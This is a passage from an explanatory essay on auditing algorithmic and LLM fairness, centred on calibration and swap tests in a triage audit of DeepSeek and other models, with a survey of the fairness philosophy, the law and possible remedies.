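*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) shows that at least one of the two simple tests must be right if two conditions hold. First, officers search every driver whose risk of carrying contraband is above the threshold for that driver's group. Second, as risk increases, the share of drivers at each risk level who are black either never falls or never rises. Under these conditions, when both tests point to discrimination against the same group, that conclusion is correct.

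To see why, suppose that the bar for black drivers is the same as for white drivers or higher.

1. If black drivers carry contraband less often overall, the condition implies that fewer of them are above any given bar. A higher bar reduces their number further, so officers cannot search them more often than white drivers.
2. If black drivers carry contraband more often overall, the condition implies that those above any given bar have a higher average risk. A higher bar raises that average further, so their hit rate can't be lower than that of white drivers.

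In both cases, one of the two signs of discrimination is missing. If officers search black drivers more often and find contraband less often, they must be applying a lower threshold for searching them.

The condition can fail when one group's risk is much easier to judge than the other's. In one example from the paper, a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of one group and 38% of the other, and 62% and 67% of those borrowers repay. The combined test wrongly indicates discrimination against the second group, whose risks are more spread out. The researchers checked the condition with data on loans, bar exams, reoffending and police searches, and it held approximately in all four. In simulations based on those data, the combined test was almost always right when it indicated discrimination.

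They then applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against black drivers and pedestrians in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and it was inconclusive in nearly all the others. The outcome test alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than black people, which contradicts most earlier research. A drawback of the combined test is that an inconclusive result can mean either no discrimination or discrimination that the test missed. In the worked example above, it would be inconclusive for both the fair and the biased officers, since both search 10% of each group.

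Gaebler and Goel conclude that researchers should not rely on an outcome test alone. Many published studies of lending, policing, elections and academic publishing used one without reporting how often each group received a favourable decision. In at least one study that reported both outcomes and decision rates, the two tests pointed in different directions, so Gaebler and Goel advise caution about its finding of discrimination. Their combined test also needs accurate outcome data. Contraband finds are probably recorded reliably, but other outcomes may not be.

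An outcome test that also uses search rates is still not a swap test, because it looks for a double standard, meaning different risk thresholds for different groups. Simoiu and colleagues distinguish this from statistical discrimination, in which an officer uses race to estimate the risk itself. Suppose an officer sees the same behaviour in two drivers, estimates a 12% risk for the black driver and 8% for the white driver because of their race, and searches anyone above 10%. The threshold is the same for both, and the estimates may be accurate, but only the black driver gets searched. A test for different thresholds would not detect this, while a paired comparison would show that the decision to search depended on race. The officer is like the hospital's model in case 1, which was calibrated because it used the patient's sex.

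## When the tests disagree, which one shows unfairness?

Neither test can prove unfairness by itself, but in the triage case the swap test gives the stronger evidence. It showed that DeepSeek rated some patients as less urgent because the text described a woman. A small calibration gap doesn't contradict that finding or justify the difference in ratings. Whether the difference was unfair depends partly on whether sex was useful medical evidence for those patients, which the audit did not examine.

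### The case for calibration

Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that calibration within groups is the only common statistical criterion that fairness might require. In the paper's imaginary population, each person receives a random coin, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

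| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 marked 0.75, 8 marked 0.125 | 10 marked 0.6, 10 marked 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

No algorithm could predict better, and this one doesn't take rooms into account, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair. Yet even with equal base rates, it violates ten of the eleven criteria on Hedden's list and meets only calibration. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, fairness can't require it.

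This argument doesn't show that DeepSeek is fair. The coin algorithm would also pass a swap test, since moving someone to the other room leaves their score unchanged. Hedden's list contains only criteria that compare predictions with outcomes, so it leaves out invariance. Hedden also thinks calibration is probably not enough for fairness, which may also require an algorithm to be blind to group membership.

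Hedden acknowledges that blindness and calibration can conflict. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that room A's coins have a 10% chance of heads and room B's have a 30% chance. An algorithm then has to use the room to be calibrated within each room. Hedden would be inclined to give up blindness rather than calibration. By that reasoning, DeepSeek's flips might be acceptable if it had to use the patient's sex to give calibrated ratings. Nothing in the audit suggests that it did, and Mistral met the same calibration limit without clearly favouring either sex. But if the audit counted each patient under both labels, its calibration test doesn't show whether either model had to use sex to give calibrated ratings for real women and men.

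Some philosophers reject even Hedden's limited conclusion. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people don't usually regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, so it is hard to see why they should in algorithms. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hedden accepts that rooms, unlike race or sex, have no history of oppression and don't influence the coins. His example still shows that fairness doesn't always require equal error rates, but it gives much weaker support for relying on calibration in a hospital.

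### What does a calibrated score mean for one patient?

Each person belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. Hu (2024) makes this point in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* against a common reason for favoring calibration, which is that it seems to guarantee that a score means the same thing for everyone. In Hu's example, a score of 8 is supposed to indicate an 80% chance of an outcome. The table gives the actual rates among people with that score, in eight groups of equal size.

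| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Every row averages 80%, so the score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined. But the rate is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8. Her chance is 80% if we think of her as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we think of her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three facts. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these figures the reference class problem.

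Checking more groups helps only if they include the right ones. No imperfect model can be calibrated for every possible group, because one can always define a group of only the people it got wrong. Hu adds that anyone who knew the right group for each person could look up the rate in that group and would no longer need calibration as a safeguard.

Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, they argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for a system that makes many predictions, although those tools can't settle the right probability for one individual.

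Hu's objection applies to the triage audit, which pooled all complaints when it compared women's and men's admission rates. DeepSeek's bias varied widely between complaints and was strongest for chest pain. The admission rate for all women at level 3 is therefore a poor guide to what level 3 means for a woman with chest pain.

### Can matching reconcile the criteria?

Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, argues that matching can resolve the conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive values. Matching means comparing only people who are alike in the relevant respects.

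In the earlier example where half the men with mild symptoms stayed home, the model rated 75% of the admitted women and 86% of the admitted men as urgent. If the auditor matches each man with a woman who has the same symptoms, 50 of the 100 women with mild symptoms drop out of the comparison. The share of admitted patients rated urgent is then 86% for both sexes, and the admission rates at each rating are still equal.

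Matching doesn't remove the conflict between calibration and invariance. In the hospital where sex predicted admission, women and men had the same mix of symptoms, yet no model could have both properties. Beigang also proves that, under certain conditions, a counterfactually fair algorithm must violate both equal error rates and equal predictive values. The thesis proposes replacing counterfactual fairness with a more permissive criterion called causal relevance fairness.

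### Is every change after a swap unfair?

The swap test matches a common idea of discrimination. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, an American court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Phenomenal World (2019) notes that Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal modelling, cites this decision in support of a causal theory of discrimination. On this view, DeepSeek treated a woman unequally if it moved her down the queue because of her sex, however well calibrated its ratings were for women.

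The main objection is that a patient's sex can be medical evidence. The disorder that the models suspected in Wong's young female headache patients is more common in such women, so a doctor who ignored sex would be discarding evidence. But if the symptoms were urgent in either sex, as Wong argued, sex could help with the diagnosis without justifying a longer wait.

Urgency also depends on how dangerous a missed diagnosis would be. Young and Matthews cite research which found that, among patients hospitalised with heart attacks, women under 50 died more than twice as often as men of the same age. Suppose a young woman with chest pain were half as likely as a young man to be having a heart attack, but twice as likely to die if she was having one. They would be equally likely to die of a heart attack, so her lower chance of having one would be no reason to make her wait longer.

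*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning (2026)* classifies differences between the diagnoses models list for men and women, and gives an example of a more worrying change. The man's list includes pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lung, while the woman's has a panic attack instead. Defending that substitution would require evidence that women with the same symptoms have clots less often, and that the difference is large enough to justify leaving clots off the list.

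One practical check is whether doctors also change their advice when the patient's description is edited. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten doctors and five models whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the description more colourful or more uncertain. They excluded cases with gender-specific medical terms before editing gender, and no doctor saw two versions of the same case.

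They then looked only at cases where the doctors' majority answer stayed the same after the edit. On these cases, the doctors' average accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 14.2 points for DeepSeek-R1-32B (a different model from the one in the triage audit), 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 1.3 for MedGemma-27B.

The selection of cases partly explains why the doctors look so stable. The figures also combine gender edits with changes of tone, and the tone changes had the larger effect on several models, so the figures don't measure the effect of sex alone. The method can still identify cases where experts saw no reason to change their advice. Their agreement is useful evidence, though doctors may share a bias.

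### When equal treatment is the mistake

Stanford researchers argue that fairness tests for language models focus too much on treating groups alike. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) found that 32 of the 37 such tests they reviewed gave models higher scores for ignoring group differences. They point out that checking whether an answer changes when the group does is popular partly because it is easy. Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* (2025) describes an answer from Google's Gemini that a synagogue hiring a rabbi must treat Catholic and Jewish applicants alike. That is wrong under American law.

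Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them the same. Some have factual answers, such as which group an employer may legally prefer. Others depend on values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. The researchers used two measures:

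- Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for different treatment on which the model picks the right group.
- Contextual awareness takes those correct answers as a share of themselves plus all the cases where the model wrongly treats the groups differently on the other questions.

For example, a model might pick the right group in 600 of 1,000 cases and wrongly distinguish between groups in 200 of the other 1,000. It would score 0.6 for difference awareness and 600/800 = 0.75 for contextual awareness. A model that always answers "both the same" scores zero for difference awareness.

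GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored nearly perfectly on two popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on either new measure. Telling larger models to avoid bias lowered their difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to say that neither sex was. Prompting the models to notice differences raised their difference awareness but also made them draw distinctions where they shouldn't.

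A newer study, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models may recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment. The researchers asked ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, to decide whether a question called for different treatment before answering it. On the four value-based question sets, this method produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. Difference awareness alone can't show whether the models also made more unjustified distinctions. Correcting a model's first decision also didn't always improve its final answer.

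This work shows that failing a swap test isn't always a fault, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek was right to treat women differently. Wang and colleagues state that their questions don't cover medical reasons for treating groups differently. Defending DeepSeek would require evidence of such reasons for each complaint, starting with the nine-to-one imbalance for chest pain.

### Can anyone change only a patient's sex?

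A deeper objection is that the swap test rests on a mistaken view of what race and sex are. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) criticises studies that treat race as something that can change while the rest of a person stays the same. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy wears white make-up to find out how New Yorkers treat a white man.

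The argument has three main steps:

1. A swap isolates the effect of race only if changing race leaves everything else relevant about the person unchanged.
2. Racial categories are the product of slavery, segregation and other social practices, and they shape how people interpret a person's other traits. Someone who changes a name or skin colour changes only a sign of race, and may also change what the other traits mean.
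3. "Discrimination" both describes an action and condemns it. Deciding whether an action deserves the word therefore takes a moral theory and an account of the social category, as well as a measured effect.

Kohler-Hausmann writes about race and says only that the analysis has "modified implications" for sex, but the concern carries over to triage records. Young and Matthews cite a review that found clinicians more often attribute women's pain to psychological causes. If a nurse wrote "anxiety" for a woman but would have written "chest pain" for a man, changing the sex on the woman's record leaves "anxiety" in place. The edited record therefore doesn't show what the hospital would have written for a man with the same illness.

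*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses several accounts of what experiments on discrimination change. Greiner and Rubin propose that they change a decision maker's perception of race, not race itself. Sen and Wasow divide race into components, some of which an experimenter can change. Weinberger finds the perception account incomplete. For example, an employer's perception of an applicant's race can explain a rejection, but not why earlier discrimination left the applicant with fewer qualifications. The account also requires details that a hiring experiment doesn't need, such as who perceived the applicant's race and when.

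Weinberger answers that an audit changes a signal, such as a name on a résumé, that carries information about race. An auditor can test how an employer responds to that signal without claiming that race is nothing more than a name, so the method is compatible with the view that society constructs race. Whether something counts as a signal of race still depends on social facts and moral judgements.

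DeepSeek's results fit this account well. Changing the name clearly affected the direction of its flips only when the new name signalled a different sex.

The debate continues, partly because much depends on it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with racial discrimination, so these researchers' studies could support or discredit claims in court. For triage, the objection narrows what the swap test can establish but doesn't make the test meaningless. Replacing "female" with "male" in a text is a well-defined change that shows how the model responds to those words in that record. The test doesn't show how sex shaped the record, and it can't replace the moral judgement in the third step.

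### May a careful reasoner use base rates?

Even an accurate generalisation can lead someone to wrong an individual. In 1995 the African American historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club on the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. If most of the black men in the club were staff, her guess may have been statistically reasonable.

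The philosopher Tamar Gendler used this case in 2011 to argue that people who ignore such base rates give up accurate information. Defenders of moral encroachment, including Rima Basu and Renée Bolinger, reply that how morally bad a mistake would be affects how much evidence a person needs before believing something about someone. Hedden observes that the woman's belief that Franklin was staff would seem objectionable even if she had never acted on it.

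The same reply allows for considering a patient's sex in medicine, as long as a small statistical difference isn't enough to send someone to the back of the queue. Suppose 12% of men and 8% of women with the same description are having a heart attack, and the hospital immediately sees anyone whose risk is above 2%. A model can use those base rates and still give women and men the same urgency level. DeepSeek changed the urgency level itself, which would need a stronger justification than a difference in probability.

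### Is the outcome itself biased?

Calibration can also hide unfairness if the recorded outcome is biased. Young and Matthews cite Obermeyer and colleagues' 2019 study of a healthcare algorithm that affected millions of patients. The algorithm used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. Its score tracked cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so an auditor who checked calibration against cost would have found little wrong. But the score underestimated how ill Black patients were, because cost understates illness in a group that receives less care.

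Hospital admission can cause the same problem. Suppose a hospital admits every man who needs a bed but only three quarters of the women who do, and a model assigns 100 women and 100 men to level 3.

| Patients at level 3 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a bed | 60 | 45 |
| Admitted | 45 | 45 |

The calibration gap is zero for admission but 15 percentage points for need. Women at level 3 are sicker than men at level 3, so the model underestimated their urgency. If it had placed equally sick women and men at that level, with 45 in each group needing a bed, the hospital would have admitted only about 34 of the women. The calibration gap for admission would then have been 11 points, and the better model would have exceeded the audit's three-point limit.

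It is unclear whether this happened in the triage audit. Young and Matthews cite evidence that women with heart problems wait longer and receive less thorough tests, but that doesn't show how the Boston hospital made its admission decisions. Biased admissions could have hidden some of DeepSeek's bias if the calibration test used only the original patients, but not in the same way if it counted each patient under both labels, because both versions had the same outcome.

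The swap test avoids this problem because it doesn't use outcomes, but it can still miss a biased model. A model trained to predict cost would pass a race swap if race weren't among its inputs, and still underestimate illness in patients who had received less care. Measuring outcomes by confirmed diagnosis instead of admission wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either, because a heart attack that nobody tested for may never enter the record.

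## What should an audit measure to catch both kinds of bias?

An audit needs a swap test on counterfactual pairs and a calibration test on real patients with known outcomes. None of the four laws below requires either test. When the two tests disagree, the most useful follow-up is to check what happened to the real patients whose ratings depended on their stated sex.

### What do current rules require?

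| Rule | Main requirement | Reveals miscalibration by group? | Reveals directional bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Selection rates for hiring tools | No | Not reliably |
| US health rule, Section 1557 | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination risks | Only if the hospital chooses to test for it | Only if the hospital chooses to test for it |
| EU AI Act | Examination of datasets for bias | Only if the developer chooses to test for it | Only if the developer chooses to test for it |
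| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Documentation, notices and human review | No | No |

New York City's law, the most specific, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool that has not had a bias audit within the past year. The audit must calculate a selection rate for each sex and each race or ethnicity category used in federal reporting, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023). The city's *Bias Audit* rule also requires an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate.

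These figures can look perfect for a biased tool. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men are qualified for a job. A tool selects all the qualified men but rejects 10 of the qualified women because of their sex. It selects 40% of each group, so the impact ratio is 1. A swap test would find that changing the sex on those 10 women's applications reverses the decision. A calibration test would find a gap of 17 percentage points among rejected applicants, because 10 of the 60 women were qualified and none of the 60 men were.

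Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule under it requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that support decisions about patient care and use inputs such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. A triage model given the text "59-year-old female" has such an input, but the rule doesn't specify how to test it. Hospitals looking for these inputs might miss a tool that predicts cost without using race, although the general ban would still apply.

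The EU AI Act, also adopted in 2024, lists emergency triage systems as high-risk. Developers of such systems must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. The Act doesn't specify how to measure bias or how much is allowed.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on January 1, 2027, replacing a 2024 act that the state never implemented (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new act drops the earlier act's impact assessments, mandatory risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care. Developers must disclose a tool's known limitations and risks, so a developer would probably have to report a directional bias it had found, but would have nothing to report if it had never looked for one. People who receive an adverse decision can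 ask for a human review, but a single patient cannot know that the model would have rated a man with the same symptoms as more urgent.

### What does each combination of results mean?

In the table below, a model passes the swap test if it shows no clear directional bias and its output flips no more often after swaps than after harmless edits.

| Calibration | Swap test | Possible explanations | Next test |
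|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Sex predicts nothing further and the model ignores it; biases for different complaints cancel out; the model relies on a stand-in for sex; the audit is too small | Repeat both tests for each complaint, then with another outcome |
| Pass | Fail | Sex predicts the outcome and the model uses it; the model makes less use of women's symptoms than men's; the bias is too small to show up in outcome rates | Check the disputed cases, as described below |
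| Fail | Pass | Sex predicts the outcome and the model ignores it; a broad level mixes patients with different risks; the hospital holds women and men to different standards | Compare women and men with the same level and similar symptoms, then use another outcome |
| Fail | Fail | The label shifts ratings too far, not far enough or in the wrong direction | Compare the directions of the two results |

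If a model fails only the calibration test, comparing men and women with similar symptoms helps narrow down the cause. If the gap disappears, it probably came from a broad level in which one sex had more of the sicker patients. If the gap remains, sex predicts the outcome in a way that the recorded symptoms don't capture. A second outcome, such as a confirmed diagnosis, can then help show whether the difference comes from the patients' illnesses or the hospital's decisions.

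If a model fails both tests, the directions of the failures suggest what a remedy would do. Suppose the swap test shows that the model rates women as less urgent than men. If the hospital also admits more of the women than of the men at each level, the label is probably lowering sick women's scores, and removing its effect should reduce both problems. But if the hospital admits fewer of the women at each level, the model already rates women as more urgent than their admission rates suggest, so removing the label's effect would widen the calibration gap.

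### How to run a fuller audit

1. **Set the thresholds first.** The auditor decides how small a bias would still matter and calculates how many patients are needed to detect it. For the swap test, an 80% chance of detection takes roughly 7.85 × flip rate ÷ surplus² pairs, where the surplus is the net share of pairs that flip against women. With a flip rate of 12%, detecting a surplus of 2% takes about 2,400 pairs, and detecting 1% takes about 9,400. The calibration test needs its own calculation and usually far more patients.

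2. **Repeat identical inputs.** Every model should rate each description several times under each label, through the same provider and with the same settings. Disagreements between identical inputs measure the noise, which varied enormously between models in the triage audit.

3. **Add harmless edits.** The auditor paraphrases a similar amount of text without changing its meaning, and separately replaces the name with another of the same sex and race. If these edits cause as many flips as changing the patient's sex, the flip rate says little about sex.

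4. **Report the direction with an interval.** If b pairs flip against women and c against men out of n pairs, the surplus is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. DeepSeek's surplus of 4.4% has a 95% interval of 3.7% to 5.1%.

5. **Test calibration on real patients only.** Each patient should appear once, with their recorded sex and the rating of their original description. The auditor reports the gap at every level with its sign and an interval. If the sample contains more very sick patients than the hospital normally sees, the results need reweighting to match the hospital's usual mix.

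6. **Break both results down by complaint.** DeepSeek's nine-to-one imbalance for chest pain was much less visible in its overall ratio. But eight complaints and five levels produce 40 calibration gaps, and about two of them would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The auditor should therefore choose the most important complaints in advance, or correct for the number of comparisons.

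7. **Continue after deployment.** Young and Matthews recommend running counterfactual tests in production and recording each model recommendation alongside the level that staff finally assigned. An update to the model can change either result, so the auditor should repeat both tests after each one.

### Checking the disputed cases

When a model passes the calibration test but fails the swap test, the auditor needs to know whether sex was useful evidence for the patients whose ratings changed. One way to find out is to take the patients whose female version the model rated as less urgent, and compare outcomes between the actual women and men among them. If the model was right to treat the two versions differently, the women should have had the outcome less often than the men.

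Suppose that for 800 pairs, the model puts the female version at level 3 and the male version at level 2 on every repeated run. Half of the patients are actually women, and their recorded symptoms are similar to the men's. The table shows three possible results.

| Real women admitted | Real men admitted | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 160 of 400 (40%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | Sex predicts admission for these patients, and the model shifted its ratings in the right direction |
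| 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | Sex predicts nothing further, so the outcome gives no reason to rate the women lower |
| 240 of 400 (60%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | The women were more likely to need admission, and the model shifted its ratings in the wrong direction |

The top row resembles case 1, in which a calibrated model used sex because sex predicted admission. Even then, a lower chance of admission may not justify a longer wait if a missed diagnosis would be more dangerous for a woman. The middle row resembles case 3, in which the model ignored women's symptoms. A small difference, such as 48% against 52%, would be harder to interpret because it could justify a different level only for patients very close to the borderline.

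The check resembles an outcome test of police searches, but it is less prone to infra-marginality because it leaves out patients the model would have rated urgent either way.

The comparison is fair only if the real women and men have similar records. If the men in the disputed group were older, they might need admission more often for that reason alone. The auditor should compare patients who moved between the same two levels, and match or adjust for age, complaint and vital signs.

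The check is also less precise when there are few disputed cases. With 400 patients of each sex, the difference in admission rates has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. DeepSeek had about 770 flips against women, including those caused by noise, so its overall margin would be at least as large. For chest pain it had only 91, which would give a margin of about 20 points. Young and Matthews had the data to run this check but did not report doing so.

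A biased outcome can make the result misleading. Suppose 60% of the women and 60% of the men in the disputed group need a bed, but the hospital admits all of the men who need one and only two thirds of the women who do. The admission rates would be 40% for women and 60% for men, as in the top row, and the hospital's bias would make the model's bias look justified. Equal admission rates, as in the middle row, could likewise hide that the women were sicker.

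An auditor can repeat the check with other outcomes. The Boston records include transfers to intensive care and deaths up to a year after discharge. Neither measures urgency perfectly, since doctors also decide who goes to intensive care, and a death may reflect poor treatment rather than the patient's condition on arrival. But the conclusion is stronger if several outcomes with different weaknesses give the same result.

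### Does blinding fix both problems?

Removing the patient's sex from the text makes a model invariant to the stated label, apart from noise. This improves calibration only if the label was making calibration worse. In case 1, where sex predicted admission, hiding it would turn a calibrated model into the case 2 model, with a gap of ten percentage points. The triage audit reported calibration gaps only for the ordinary prompt, so it doesn't show how removing the patient's sex affected them.

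Blinding also made the models agree less with nurses. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, Gemini's agreement fell only from 0.598 to 0.584, but DeepSeek's fell from 0.535 to 0.446 and Nemotron's from 0.436 to 0.208. The blind prompt also removed age, which may explain much of the drop. A hospital could hide the name and sex but keep the age.

Telling a model to ignore sex is much less reliable than removing it. The audit's "debiased" prompt lowered Gemini's ratio of flips against women to flips against men from 1.34 to 1.10, but raised GPT's flip rate from 9.9% to 38.1% and changed its ratio from 1.11 to 0.80. GPT's new figures imply that flips against men exceeded flips against women by about 4.2% of pairs, nearly as large as DeepSeek's original surplus against women.

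In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested such instructions on 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They measured the average distance in log-odds between each answer and the one the same model gave when race and gender were absent.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
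| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, but they moved individual answers further from the blinded ones. An audit that measured only average bias would have missed this side effect.

Christian and Mazor also let the models send a redacted question to a fresh copy of themselves. The models mostly followed the copy's answer, but they used the option in at most 35% of cases, and Qwen often left gendered pronouns in the question. A hospital can avoid both problems by having its own software redact the text before the model sees it.

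### Does averaging over both versions work?

Another remedy is to run the model on both versions of each patient and average the two scores. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose this for models that return probabilities:

new score = ½ × [f(x, female) + f(x, male)].

The new score is the same whichever sex is listed in the patient's record, and it differs from each original score by half the effect of the swap. Its effect on calibration depends on why the original scores differed. In case 1, averaging gives the same scores as the case 2 model, so it produces the same ten-point calibration gap as blinding.

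Averaging helps in case 3. Men scored 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 depending on their symptoms, while all women scored 0.4, so averaging the two scores at each symptom level gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Women with severe symptoms now reach the cut-off of 0.5 and get a reserved bed, as men with severe symptoms still do. Women and men with the same score have the same admission rate, so there is no calibration gap. The scores no longer equal the admission rates, but one conversion table for both sexes would correct them.

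Arévalo and Oliva tested averaging on census, reoffending and credit data. They measured accuracy, selection rates and error rates, but not calibration. The results varied by model. On census data, averaging narrowed the selection-rate gap of a logistic regression from 18.7 to 11.6 percentage points and lowered its accuracy by 0.3 points. With a random forest, the gap barely changed, from 19.3 to 18.4 points.

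They also state a theorem that the remaining error-rate gap is at most half the average effect of a swap, and suggest using this bound to certify models. The theorem is false when the groups have different features. In the earlier hospital example, where half the men with mild symptoms stayed home, the model ignored sex, so a swap had no effect and the bound would be zero. Yet among patients who were not admitted, the model rated 33% of the women and 50% of the men as urgent.

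Urgency levels are harder to combine than probabilities. Young and Matthews describe taking the more common answer, but when the two answers differ, neither is more common. A hospital could use the more urgent level, which would remove the label's effect without lowering anyone's level. For DeepSeek, this would raise the level of about 8% of women and 4% of men, so more patients would compete for urgent care.

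### Can developers train models to be invariant?

In October 2026, Demir and colleagues reported on four ways of training a small Qwen model to respond consistently to prompts that differed only in race or gender. They found that the common practice of training with a reward model, which scores how good each answer is, made answers more helpful but also increased bias, partly because the reward model gave identical answers different scores depending on the person described.

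Their most effective method for open-ended answers takes answers written for a man, changes them to refer to a woman, and compares them with answers written for a woman. The reward model scores both sets under the same prompt, and training pushes their average scores together. The method then repeats this with the genders swapped. All four methods slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. One that made the model's next-word predictions similar under both prompts did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse on open-ended answers, so an audit should test the kind of output the hospital will use.

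The study did not measure calibration by group. In principle, training for invariance carries the same risk as blinding, because it can make a model ignore sex when sex predicts the outcome. Demir and colleagues reduced this risk by labelling each pair of prompts according to whether the demographic difference should affect the answer. When they applied their methods only to pairs where it should not, the model's answers to the other prompts remained as good as before. For triage, doctors would have to make that judgement for each complaint before training.

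Correcting calibration directly can have the opposite side effect. Young and Matthews mention adjusting a model's scores separately for women and men. In case 2, this would close the calibration gap but destroy invariance, as multicalibration did.
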